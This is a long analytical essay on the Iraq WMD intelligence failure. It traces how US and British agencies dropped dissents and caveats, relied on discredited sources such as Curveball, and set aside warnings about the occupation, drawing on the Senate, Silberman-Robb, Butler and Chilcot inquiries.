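In December 2002 the CIA left the dissent out of a paper altogether. Iraq had just submitted a declaration of its weapons programmes to the UN, and the CIA wrote a response titled *U.S. Analysis of Iraq's Declaration*. Its only two points about the nuclear programme were that Iraq had failed to explain the tubes and had failed to admit seeking uranium from Niger. The State Department's bureau had disputed both claims in writing two months earlier, and the Energy Department had disputed the first. Analysts from both departments had helped to review the declaration, but according to the Senate committee they had left before the CIA drew up talking points for the White House. The analysis went to the president without their comments. A State Department analyst complained by email, and a week later the CIA issued a second version,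 still without the dissents. The title attributed the paper to the whole government, and anyone who had not read the NIE would have had no reason to doubt that the whole government agreed with it.

### The public white paper

Three days after the agencies approved the NIE they published an unclassified version, usually called the white paper. Few members of the public could have known how much it differed from the original, because the White House did not release excerpts of the classified text until July 2003, after the invasion. An appendix by the Parliament of Australia underlines the words that the earlier version had left out. The Senate committee also compared the two texts, and the main changes were these:

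| Subject | Classified key judgements | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees with the majority | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Nuclear programme | The State Department bureau explains its dissent | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding it |
| Biological programme | "We judge" that most parts have grown since the Gulf War | Most parts have grown |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably a few hundred tons |
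| Drones | The Air Force thinks they are mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Biological attack on the United States | Likely if Saddam feared for his regime, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could potentially carry one out |

Nearly every change made the danger look greater or more certain, but the officials involved gave the committee ordinary reasons for the changes. The White House had asked for a public paper in May, before anyone had requested an NIE. The officer in charge did not know whose name would be on it, so he told the drafter to avoid "we", since readers would not know who that meant. He thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was a judgement. The drafters left out the names of the dissenting agencies because Iraq might otherwise learn which innocent explanations Americans would believe.

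The second reason has some force, although the white paper disclosed the supposed cover story anyway by mentioning that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. The first is weaker, because the agencies' 1998 white paper used "we" only once and still expressed uncertainty with words such as "probably" and "apparently". The drafters in 2002 could have replaced "we judge" with another caveat, but in several places they deleted it without a replacement.

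### The September dossier

British readers had less protection to start with, because JIC papers carried no dissents and the only safeguard was the committee's own account of how much it knew. The JIC had warned ministers in classified papers that it had little intelligence on parts of Iraq's programmes. The government's dossier of September 2002 omitted these warnings, and Butler's committee concluded that readers might have thought the intelligence behind it was much fuller and firmer than it was. The dossier claimed that Iraq could have some of its weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order, but did not explain that this probably meant short-range battlefield munitions. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff had objected to the wording of this and other passages.

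The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text of the September 2002 dossier. The chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) took charge of the drafting, and the committee accepted the result as its own. The inquiry found that the intelligence had not established Iraq's weapons production "beyond doubt", contrary to the claim in Tony Blair's foreword, and that the JIC should have told him so. Readers were unlikely to notice that the foreword expressed Blair's belief while the chapters contained the committee's judgements.

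The dossier was meant both to assess the intelligence and to make the case for a policy. Assessors word their findings so that nobody relies on the evidence more than it warrants, while people arguing for a policy select and arrange evidence to persuade. When one document does both, the argument gains authority from the assessors' involvement, and the assessors lose their reason to dwell on gaps. Butler's committee thought combining the two had been a mistake. Chilcot's inquiry agreed and recommended that those who assess intelligence should not also have to argue for the policy.

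The Chilcot inquiry's lessons also included that assessments should keep facts apart from opinion and belief, and should describe both how strong the evidence is and how likely an event is, since an analyst can think something probable on very weak evidence. The inquiry warned that people can come to treat a supposition as certain simply by repeating what everyone already accepts.

Separating intelligence assessment from making the government's case would have let Parliament see how little the JIC knew, but it would not have corrected the committee's underlying mistake, since its classified papers also assumed that Iraq had weapons. If assessors have no part in the government's case, ministers may exaggerate in drafts that no one who knows the intelligence has read. Assessors could reduce that risk by checking a minister's text for accuracy without putting their name to it.

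### The attorney general's advice

The same thing happened to a legal opinion, though there was no secret source to protect. In November 2002 the Security Council passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had to advise whether the resolution was enough to revive the Council's 1990 authorization of force or whether the Council would have to decide again. Until 7 March 2003, Blair and his chief of staff asked that Goldsmith's views stay within a small group. Goldsmith agreed, and in January he gave a draft to Blair alone.

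In his formal advice of 7 March, Lord Goldsmith wrote that the safest course would be to obtain a second resolution. He thought a "reasonable case" could be made for going without one, but he was not confident that a court would accept it. To make that case, the government would need "hard evidence" that Iraq was not complying, and the inspectors' views would be highly significant. The inspectors were then reporting that Iraq's cooperation was imperfect but improving.

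The Iraq Inquiry traces how these qualifications disappeared over the next ten days:

- On 11 March Blair told a meeting of ministers and military chiefs that Goldsmith's advice "made it clear that a reasonable case could be made". The chief of the defence staff and the government's senior solicitor then asked for a plain answer, because soldiers and civil servants needed to know whether they would be acting lawfully.
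- By 13 March Goldsmith had decided that, on balance, there was a secure legal basis for war without a second resolution.
- On 14 March his office told Blair that this view required Blair himself to be satisfied that Iraq was in breach of resolution 1441. Blair's office confirmed it the next day, in terms the inquiry called "perfunctory", and nobody formally recorded his grounds.
- On 17 March the Cabinet received the text of Goldsmith's short written answer to a parliamentary question. It stated the government's legal position but not the arguments against it, and did not explain how the government had concluded that Iraq was in breach.

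The request for a plain answer was fair, since a soldier cannot act on a "reasonable case". Goldsmith was also entitled to change his mind, and the text given to the Cabinet was his own. But ministers were deciding whether to accept the legal risk, so they needed to know how large it was. Some, including the foreign and defence secretaries, had seen the advice of 7 March, but other ministers with direct responsibilities, including Gordon Brown, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had not. The inquiry concluded that the Cabinet should have received written advice setting out the legal basis for war and the risk of a challenge.

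### Why a footnote did not require an answer

A dissent could lose force without anyone suppressing it. People who shortened a text usually started from its main conclusion, and the officials waiting for it wanted something they could use. A caveat takes up space in a headline and makes a speech less persuasive, so an editor who is only trying to be brief will tend to cut it. The next editor works from the shorter text and may not know that anything is missing.

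The rules for an NIE also made it easy to stop arguing, because the majority did not have to reply to a dissent. In August 2003, Tenet defended the estimate partly by saying that the agencies "encourage dissent and reflect it in alternative views" (Tenet 2003). The NIE did record dissents, and an Energy Department analyst even told the Senate committee that it had turned out fair, because "we got our position in there about the tubes".

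Giving more weight to the agency with the most expertise would have helped only partly. The Silberman-Robb commission complained that the "democratic" process gave too little weight to the Energy Department's nuclear specialists, and the Air Force was likewise the leading authority on drones. But the Army's centre was the leading authority on rockets, and it was wrong about the tubes. One set of experts said the tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges and another said they were unsuitable for rockets, so someone needed to check the facts.

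That would not have been difficult. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications to compare them with the tubes. The CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. If the NIE's managers had required the majority to explain why the tubes had the same dimensions as Iraq's rockets, the CIA would have had to make the comparison. UN nuclear inspectors investigated that winter and interviewed an Iraqi engineer, who said he had tightened the tolerances because his ministry wanted a better rocket without major design changes. They matched his account to the purchasing records. On 7 March 2003 they reported that they had found no evidence of any use for the tubes except rockets. Two years later the CIA had still not published a reassessment.

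## How doubts about key sources failed to travel

Anyone who read the whole NIE could learn that experts disagreed about the aluminium tubes, but it did not mention the doubts about Curveball, the informant behind the claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and the Silberman-Robb commission found that they had relied mainly on Curveball for that judgment. In Britain, senior officials used a secret report to settle an argument over the September dossier, and kept the report from the experts who had objected.

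### An informant the Americans could not question

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. German intelligence (unnamed in the commission's published text) questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected human intelligence for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that service sent out almost 100 reports from him. He described several mobile plants, said one had been making biological agents since 1997, and claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers.

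The Germans would not let American officers interview Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans. The Defense HUMINT Service made no attempt to check on him by other means. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and believed that if analysts found the reports credible, the source was validated. But analysts can check only whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and compatible with the access the source claims to have. They cannot tell from a report whether he held the job he describes or what he hopes to gain. The NIE's drafters called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that the plants he described were technically feasible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

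One American met Curveball, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA who tried in May 2000 to establish whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. That year two foreign services pointed out that pictures of the site he had described showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, although it still believed much of what he said.

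None of this proved that Curveball was lying, but the agencies grew more certain as the warnings accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was producing at least three agents, and in September 2002 Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile plants.

### The argument inside the CIA

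Around the time the NIE was going to press, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans had lunch with one of their representatives and asked again for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative answered that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that, to avoid embarrassment, his service would deny all this if anyone asked officially. The division chief said he passed the warning to his superiors' office, his own staff and the CIA's weapons analysis centre (WINPAC). But he thought the warning was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

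On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide how far to trust Curveball. The division's group chief, who handled relations with Germany, argued against using his information. Nobody at the CIA had been able to vet him. His reporting had improved markedly over time, then fallen off once he received the German equivalent of a green card. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. The group chief answered that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that he had seen weapons work there.

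The assistant regarded the analyst as the master of the case, and her view prevailed. The analyst could judge whether such a plant would work, and American contractors had replicated the design and found that it did. But a chemical engineer could make up a workable design, so the test did not show that Iraq had built such a plant. The group chief's division was better placed to judge whether Curveball was telling the truth, and it had the Germans' private warning.

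The warning also became milder whenever someone wrote it down. Before the meeting, the group chief had written in an email that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit". The assistant's memorandum after the meeting began with the agencies' "exhaustive review" and their finding that Curveball was credible. It did not mention until a later question-and-answer section that the Germans might be downgrading their own view. The commission quotes no message from the division that uses the word "fabricator".

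### Who was told before Powell's speech

In late January 2003 Powell began a series of long meetings at CIA headquarters to remove doubtful claims from his speech to the UN. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information and urged serious thought before using it. A week later McLaughlin's assistant asked the division to find out where Curveball was and what the reaction in Germany was likely to be in the days after the speech. He wanted to avoid "unwelcome surprises", such as Curveball talking to the press.

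The officer who had met Curveball in 2000 also read the draft of Powell's speech, and later told Senate staff that it had convinced him he had to go on record. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* quotes his email, in which he asked for further inquiry before the government used the information as the "backbone" of a major finding. The email reached supervisors in the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which ran the agency's human sources, on 4 February, the day before Powell spoke.

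The officials involved disagree about how far the doubts travelled by word of mouth:

| Occasion | The operations officer's account | The superior's account |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 December 2002 | The group chief says she took her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of operations, who told her that the judgement belonged to analysts | Pavitt does not recall the meeting, but says he would have agreed that it was the analysts' decision |
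| Shortly before the speech | The division chief says he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin said he hoped it was not true | McLaughlin remembers no such meeting and says the division chief never told him this |
| Night of 4 February 2003 | The division chief says he told Tenet by telephone that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted | Tenet confirms the call, but says they did not discuss Curveball and that he heard of no concerns until well after the main fighting |

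The Silberman-Robb commission took no testimony under oath and did not rule on whose memory was right. Pavitt and the group chief both remembered the division chief telling them about the second conversation around that time, which gives his account some support. McLaughlin recalled strong assurances from the WINPAC analyst that the reporting was sound. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case against Curveball. It found no evidence that anyone at the CIA told Powell about the doubts.

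On 5 February Powell told the Security Council about the mobile plants. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, he held up a vial of powder and said that amount of a biological weapon could kill thousands of people.

How the CIA had divided the knowledge matters more than the disagreement over who said what. The division chief and Pavitt knew of problems with Curveball but said they had not realised how much of the biological case depended on him. McLaughlin knew how important Curveball was but denied knowing how serious the doubts were. The WINPAC analysts knew about the doubts and his importance, and believed him anyway. A short note listing the main source for each claim in the speech, sent to the people who handled those sources, would have connected the doubts about Curveball with his importance to the case.

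### Nobody's job to correct the record

In another case the agencies had already identified a fabricator and still used his report. A source connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had claimed in early 2002 that Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service judged that he was making things up, and in May the Defense HUMINT Service issued a fabrication notice. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which report it applied to. By July they were using the report again, and it went into the NIE and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech, but said he had not realised the information came from this source.

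The CIA was just as slow over the reports of uranium from Niger. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale, and the State Department's analysts soon warned that they might not be genuine. The CIA did not examine the documents for months. In January 2003 it cited the uranium reports in a paper for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff without mentioning the doubts. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies of the documents, it saw at once that they were forgeries. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA recalled its original reports in April, after the invasion.

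Correcting the record on Curveball took even longer. In the summer and autumn of 2003 investigators in Iraq learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. His relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the fatal accident, and travel records obtained by January 2004 confirmed it. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agencies recalled all his reports.

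In late 2003, a WINPAC analyst argued that Curveball was a fabricator. According to the commission, his office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves" and being "biased", and the analyst was later asked to leave the centre. A colleague who pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons was also told to leave. The commission relied on the analysts for these details and included no response from their managers, but it accepted that the centre had forced both men out for raising concerns. As of March 2005, WINPAC still had not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological programme.

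The CIA's inspector general gave less damaging reasons for the delay: managers were waiting for the Iraq Survey Group to finish and for a chance to question Curveball, and their own analysts disagreed. These were fair reasons for caution in 2003, but waiting to question Curveball was no longer a reason once the CIA had interviewed him. WINPAC analysts told the commission that managers also worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders and "downtown". The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) treats the removals as political, although the commission found no politicisation. The commission's case is strong for the pre-war judgements, which the analysts insisted they had believed, but weaker for the delay, because the CIA's own definition of politicisation included manipulating judgements to please policymakers.

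WINPAC may not have discouraged dissent more than other CIA analytical offices did. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of its analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical directorate. But a survey of current staff excludes anyone already forced out.

### The report Brian Jones could not see

Brian Jones headed the section of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In September 2002 he and his colleagues objected that the intelligence they had seen did not support the draft dossier's firm language on current weapons production. Their superiors told them that another report, which they could not see, justified that language.

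The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had issued that report to a handful of very senior readers on 11 September, and it issued another on the 23rd, the day before the dossier came out. The two reports claimed that Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents. SIS described the informant as "a new source on trial with direct access", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, told Butler's committee that the service had wanted as few people as possible to know the source existed during an early and very sensitive period.

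SIS had a reason for secrecy, since exposure could have led to the death of an informant in Iraq. But Jones's team included some of the few people in British intelligence who could judge the report from all technical angles. SIS's own technical experts had formed only a preliminary view. In a passage that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, investigators concluded that withholding the report made the dossier's assessment of chemical weapons production stronger than the intelligence justified. It also deprived SIS of expert help in judging its new source. The investigators thought any obstacles to letting Jones's team read the report could have been overcome.

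If Jones had seen the report, he might not have discovered that the source was unreliable, but he could have said how much the report proved if it was true. Without seeing it, he could not honestly withdraw his objection or answer the evidence against it. After retiring, he wrote in The Independent's *Intelligence chief's bombshell* that the dossier was "misleading" about Iraq's chemical and biological capability.

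After the invasion, SIS interviewed the supposed source of the information, who denied ever supplying it. The service withdrew both reports in July 2003. The officer handling the matter proposed writing to everyone who had received them, but added that how the story could have been so wrong was "not an issue" for readers.

Dearlove told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee about the withdrawal that month. The committee's September report said it had seen the restricted intelligence and understood why the JIC had relied on it but, as the Iraq Inquiry points out, did not mention that SIS had withdrawn it. SIS had told Blair in September 2002 to expect substantial further material from the same source, yet he and his defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, both said they learned of the withdrawal only through Butler's review, which reported a year after it.

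Chilcot's inquiry concluded that SIS should have told the recipients of its reports when doubts arose about key sources. The agency that issued a report has to disclose such doubts itself, because ministers have no reason to ask about a source they think is sound. It also has to do so before it is certain, because ministers might act on the source's reports while it waits for proof.

### Several reports, one source

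The NIE attributed its claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball, who supplied roughly 100 reports, and three other people, who supplied one each. Of those three, one was the exile group's known fabricator, and another took back his claims in October 2003. The third's information came through a foreign service that would not identify its source. Analysts often could not tell from CIA reports alone whether a series came from several people or from one person repeating himself.

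Several independent reports should raise an analyst's confidence much more than several reports of one person's story. Suppose an analyst begins with even odds that Iraq has mobile plants, and a source's report is three times as likely if they exist as if they do not. One report raises the probability to 75%. Four independent reports of the same strength raise it to about 99% (odds of 3^4, or 81 to 1). But if all four repeat one person's story, the probability should stay near 75%. These numbers are illustrative, and later reports from the same person can add some evidence if investigators use them to test his story.

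Allied services could make the same mistake. When they share reports without naming the sources, each may take another's version of the same story as confirmation. The Silberman-Robb commission thought this partly explained why so many Western services agreed about Iraq. Jervis was still right that these services had no need to please Washington, but their agreement was weaker evidence of Iraqi weapons than it appeared.

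In Britain, the JIC treated Curveball's reports with some caution until other human sources seemed to confirm them. The government then said in its dossier that recent intelligence "confirms" that Iraq had developed mobile facilities, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016). The informant behind the 45-minute claim supplied only five reports, but the JIC drew on them in five assessments between August 2002 and February 2003. The Inquiry records that an official later wrote that these reports were not crucial to the main judgements but had "increased our confidence" in those judgements. By 2004 SIS itself doubted the 45-minute claim.

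After the war, Butler's committee examined SIS's five main human sources on Iraq. SIS had withdrawn one source's reports, and important reports from a second were in doubt. A third had passed on some hearsay from his circle. SIS still considered the other two reliable, and their reports had been less worrying than the rest about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

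## How warnings that arrived were set aside

In the months before the war, the British and American governments also received warnings that an invasion was likely to lead to more terrorism, fighting among Iraqis and a long, difficult occupation. These warnings turned out to be largely right. Analysts and officials stated them plainly and sent them to people who could have acted on them, but the invasion went ahead.

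A leader may consider a warning and decide, for good reasons, that the risk is worth taking. He has then overridden the warning, which is his right, and Parliament and the voters can ask him to explain. But a warning can also reach a leader without anyone having to respond to it, and then nobody decides to accept the risk or prepares for it. The decision looks the same from outside in both cases, so an investigator has to look for a stated reason, a comparison with other options or a change of plan to tell which happened.

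### The JIC's warning about terrorism

On 10 February 2003 the JIC told ministers that al-Qaida and its associates would remain by far the greatest terrorist threat to the West, and that a war would increase that threat. The committee expected anti-Western feeling to grow among Muslims, including those in the West. It also saw a risk that terrorists would obtain Iraqi chemical or biological material during or after the war. The Iraq Inquiry lists similar warnings from October 2002 until the eve of the invasion.

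The last risk was awkward for Tony Blair, because his case for war depended heavily on keeping such weapons away from terrorists.

On 18 March, before the invasion, an MP asked Blair whether attacking Iraq would help al-Qaida to recruit. He replied that the terrorists had not needed a war to attack America and would grow stronger unless governments acted. Later that year he discussed the February assessment with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. He accepted that there had been a danger of "provoking the very thing you were trying to avoid", but thought it worse to leave open the possibility that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction would come together. In a written statement to the Iraq Inquiry in 2011, he said he had known of the assessment and still believed that "to have backed down because of the threat of terrorism would be completely wrong".

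The evidence shows that Blair overrode this warning. His reasons changed little in eight years, although all his direct replies to the assessment came after the invasion. His reasoning was weak on the danger he weighed against the warning. The JIC had reported in November 2001 that there was no credible evidence of Iraq passing weapons technology to terrorists, and that mutual mistrust made practical cooperation with al-Qaida unlikely. Baroness Manningham-Buller, who then headed the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the inquiry that her service had not been worried in the short or medium term about Saddam bringing terrorism and such weapons together. She also said that both the number of plots and the suspects' stated motives later showed that the invasion had increased the threat to Britain.

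Blair was entitled to worry more than his advisers did about a distant danger, but a written comparison of the risks would have made clear that he was accepting one they considered likely in order to prevent one they considered remote.

### The American papers on the occupation

In January 2003 the US National Intelligence Council completed two assessments of what might follow Saddam's removal. One of them, *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), looked three to five years ahead and described a deeply divided society. The analysts saw a significant chance that Iraqi groups would fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it, and they expected people who had suffered under the regime to take revenge on those who had served it. They thought Iraqis might welcome foreign troops at first, but that an indefinite occupation would be widely unacceptable. They also thought a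 new Iraqi government would eventually become interested in weapons of mass destruction again, unless someone guaranteed its security.

The second paper covered the surrounding region. The analysts predicted that al-Qaida would use an invasion to increase its operations and that Iran would try to shape the aftermath, according to the Associated Press (2007). They also did not expect that removing Iraq's weapons by force would make other governments in the region give up theirs, the Sun Journal reports.

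These papers reached senior officials, including Stephen Hadley, then the deputy national security adviser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*. When the Senate committee published the papers with its 2007 report, its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had planned for none of the dangers in them (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report*, 2007). This was his own view. The Sun Journal reported that the members could not agree on clear conclusions about the predictions, so they put their separate analyses in appendices.

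Republicans replied that the report exaggerated the analysts' foresight. Truthdig's *Senators Shame Bush Over Prewar Intelligence* quotes their complaint that the papers barely mentioned the possibility of a Sunni insurgency, a point the Democratic majority had voted to leave out of the report. The criticism of the forecast is fair, but a planner did not need to know which group would rebel to see that the occupation would need enough troops to keep order. According to The New Republic's *Intelligence Failure*, a later Senate report found that the administration had failed to take account of advice from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that Iraq would need a large, long-term American force.

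This evidence suggests that nobody in the White House had to respond to the warning in the January papers. That finding is less certain than a similar one about Britain would be, because the Senate committee did not examine leaders' private deliberations, and President Bush or his advisers may have discussed the risks and dismissed them.

The way the analysts divided their work also made the papers easy to set aside. They did not project what an occupying force would do, because intelligence officers usually leave policy to others. An official could therefore accept the papers' conclusions and assume that the Pentagon's plan dealt with the problems they described. The danger from Iraq's weapons and the difficulty of governing Iraq also appeared in separate documents, months apart. A review published by the CIA found signs of "systemic problems" in this split between technical analysis and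 the study of Iraqi politics and culture.

### What Britain knew about the aftermath

Blair received warnings about post-war Iraq from his own ministers, diplomats and staff. The Iraq Inquiry's examples include these:

| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2002 | Jack Straw, foreign secretary | The government needed to ask whether the benefits outweighed the risk of long and costly nation-building |
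| 6 September 2002 | Sir Christopher Meyer, ambassador to Washington | Iraq would probably make pacifying Afghanistan "look like child's play" |
| 26 September 2002 | Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff | Saddam's fall could lead to "a terrible bloodletting of revenge" |
| 19 November 2002 | The defence secretary's office | A badly handled aftermath could make the intervention a "net failure" |
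| 24 February 2003 | The British embassy in Washington | American planning was still "at a very rudimentary stage" |
| 28 February 2003 | The defence secretary's office | Britain might take on a commitment in southern Iraq that it could not easily sustain |

Blair agreed with much of this. He told his military chiefs in January that the aftermath was the main issue, and told Bush that fighting among Iraqis was the biggest risk they faced. He asked for advice, called ministers together on 6 March and told Bush he was concerned about American planning. He persuaded Bush that the UN should be "heavily involved" after the war, but that phrase did not settle who would run Iraq.

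Blair did not put one minister in charge of post-war planning or insist on testing the plans against anything worse than the best case. The inquiry also found that he never sought advice on whether Britain should change the terms of its participation because the United States had no satisfactory post-war plan. He did not make such a plan a condition of joining the invasion, and the government never formally considered doing so.

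Blair avoided setting conditions because he believed that Britain could influence Washington most by offering full support and arguing from the inside. Straw had written that the Americans must understand "we are serious about our conditions". About three weeks later, in July 2002, Blair sent Bush a note promising "I will be with you, whatever". Only officials in Blair's own office saw the note before he sent it. Straw received a copy afterwards, but the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, did not.

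The inquiry doubted that holding out for conditions would have done lasting damage to the alliance, which had survived disagreements over Suez and Vietnam, but it acknowledged that this was a matter of judgement and that Blair disagreed. If he had compared the risk to the alliance with the risk of a failed occupation and accepted the second, that would have been a decision to override the warnings. But neither ministers nor senior officials commissioned a systematic comparison of the options. Blair accepted that the danger was serious, yet nobody made him say what Britain would do if the planning did not improve.

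He told the inquiry that the difficulty of the aftermath was clear only with hindsight. The inquiry rejected this because he had received the warnings and repeated some of them himself.

Cabinet government might have forced an answer. Ministers held 46 meetings on terrorism and Afghanistan between the attacks of September 2001 and January 2002, but the Cabinet committee on defence and overseas policy last met on Iraq in March 1999. The full Cabinet touched on Iraq at 26 meetings in the year before the war and discussed the policy in substance at five. Lord Turnbull, the head of the civil service, said that Blair preferred to gather the people who would "make this thing move quickly". Blair replied that the Cabinet had discussed the options "again and again" and that most members agreed with him. He may have been right about the choice between inspections and war. But post-war planning involved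 more detail, and a committee with written advice would have been better placed to notice that Britain had no plan.

Officials below Blair kept raising the worst case but found no one responsible for it. Defence officials raised it on 6 March, the chief of joint operations on 21 March and the Treasury on 24 March, and the inquiry found that nobody acted. The JIC and the Defence Intelligence Staff had foreseen lawlessness, but the order authorising British operations contained no instructions for dealing with it. When looting spread in Basra in April, Brigadier Graham Binns, whose brigade had taken the city, concluded that the best way to stop it was to wait until "there was nothing left to loot".

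The inquiry conceded that better planning would not necessarily have prevented the violence of the following years, and Britain had limited influence over an American operation. The inquiry advised a junior partner in that position to state early what success requires, and to reconsider taking part if the larger ally will not provide it.

### Whether leaders bent the estimates

The Bush administration drew heavily on the weapons estimates, which were wrong, and seems to have made little use of the occupation forecasts, which were mostly right. Michael Heazle, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that Iraq was a failure of policy, not intelligence. In his view, leaders chose to interpret every uncertainty in favour of war. A more serious charge is politicisation, meaning that leaders' wishes changed what the analysts wrote.

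Both of the main American inquiries rejected the charge of political pressure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence in 2004 that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, although some members disagreed. The Silberman-Robb commission questioned the analysts in detail. All of them said that political pressure had never changed their conclusions, and many could not see how they could have reached different ones. The commission considered it legitimate for officials to question analysts hard, even if the officials disliked an answer or wanted support for a policy.

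The commission nevertheless described a climate that discouraged scepticism. It cited the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, the post held by Paul Pillar, who oversaw the January 2003 papers. He spoke of a "zeitgeist" in which policymakers concentrated on Iraq's weapons and analysts increasingly believed that war was inevitable. He did not think this had dictated the analysts' conclusions. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. The commission blamed the failure to explore alternatives more on poor analysis and management than on politics.

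Joshua Rovner, a scholar of intelligence, makes a stronger case in an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). He distinguishes direct politicisation, in which leaders bully analysts, from indirect politicisation, in which leaders signal which answers they will reward. Critics alleged the direct kind when Washington dismissed intelligence officials in 2025. In 2002, he argues, officials repeated the same questions so often that some analysts suspected they wanted a particular answer. Estimates then became more alarming without much new information. The upper estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile rose from 100 to 500 tons, and the agencies said for the first time that Iraq definitely had biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that this shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

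The dates count against part of Rovner's argument. The CIA had reached its views on the aluminium tubes and on biological agents by October 2001, so pressure that began in mid-2002 cannot explain them. The analysts also had an ordinary reason for the larger chemical estimate, which they inferred from the tanker truck. Two Army analysts who preferred the older figure accused the NIE's managers of deliberately leaving out their view, but the Silberman-Robb commission found that their centre had several chances to record a dissent and took none of them.

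Rovner is more persuasive about early 2003, when neither country's agencies reassessed Iraq's weapons after inspectors found nothing. The agencies had published their estimates and could not revise them without publicly admitting a mistake. He also describes a CIA officer who wanted to review contrary reports from Iraq's foreign minister and was told that the matter was now "about regime change". One remark cannot show how the agencies as a whole behaved, and the ingrained belief could also explain why they did not reassess. But political pressure better explains the agencies' failure to revisit their conclusions than the conclusions themselves.

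The inquiries' findings do not rule this out. The Silberman-Robb commission interviewed policymakers only about the agencies' work, because policymakers' use of intelligence was outside its remit. Its main evidence on pressure came from the analysts, who might not have noticed a gradual influence on their thinking and had professional reasons to deny it. Leaders could also influence the agencies by not asking questions. An analyst in Washington told Heazle that a government hoping to avoid war would have been keen to revisit the NIE once the inspectors returned.

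There is better evidence that leaders exaggerated in public. In 2008 Rockefeller said his committee had concluded that the administration made significant claims the intelligence did not support (the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*). The committee's leading Republicans called the report a waste of time and quoted Rockefeller and other Democrats using similar language before the war (the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*). The quotations show how widely politicians believed in Iraq's weapons, but not that the intelligence supported the administration's claims. In Britain, Rovner quotes a member of Blair's communications staff who wanted the dossier to advertise that its "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence. The official was trying to use the JIC's authority, which did not require changing its judgements.

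### Bad news from occupied Iraq

The Iraq Inquiry praised the British armed forces' "can do" attitude, but found that during the occupation it could keep the truth about conditions on the ground from reaching senior people. Those who brought bad news were sometimes not heard. On several occasions visitors from London, including the prime minister, the foreign secretary and the head of the army, found the situation much worse than the reports had led them to expect.

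The inquiry recommended audits to counter this optimism. Governments could change how people report, use several channels of information inside and outside government, or send decision-makers to see for themselves. Each method lets leaders check what the chain of command tells them. Visitors may still see only what their hosts choose to show them, and extra channels help only if they do not all repeat the same source.

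These remedies would have helped less with the decision to invade. By March 2003 Blair had heard about the dangers of the aftermath from his foreign secretary, the defence ministry, his ambassador in Washington and his own chief of staff. He had enough channels for warnings, but he needed a meeting at which he had to decide whether Britain would still take part without a workable plan.

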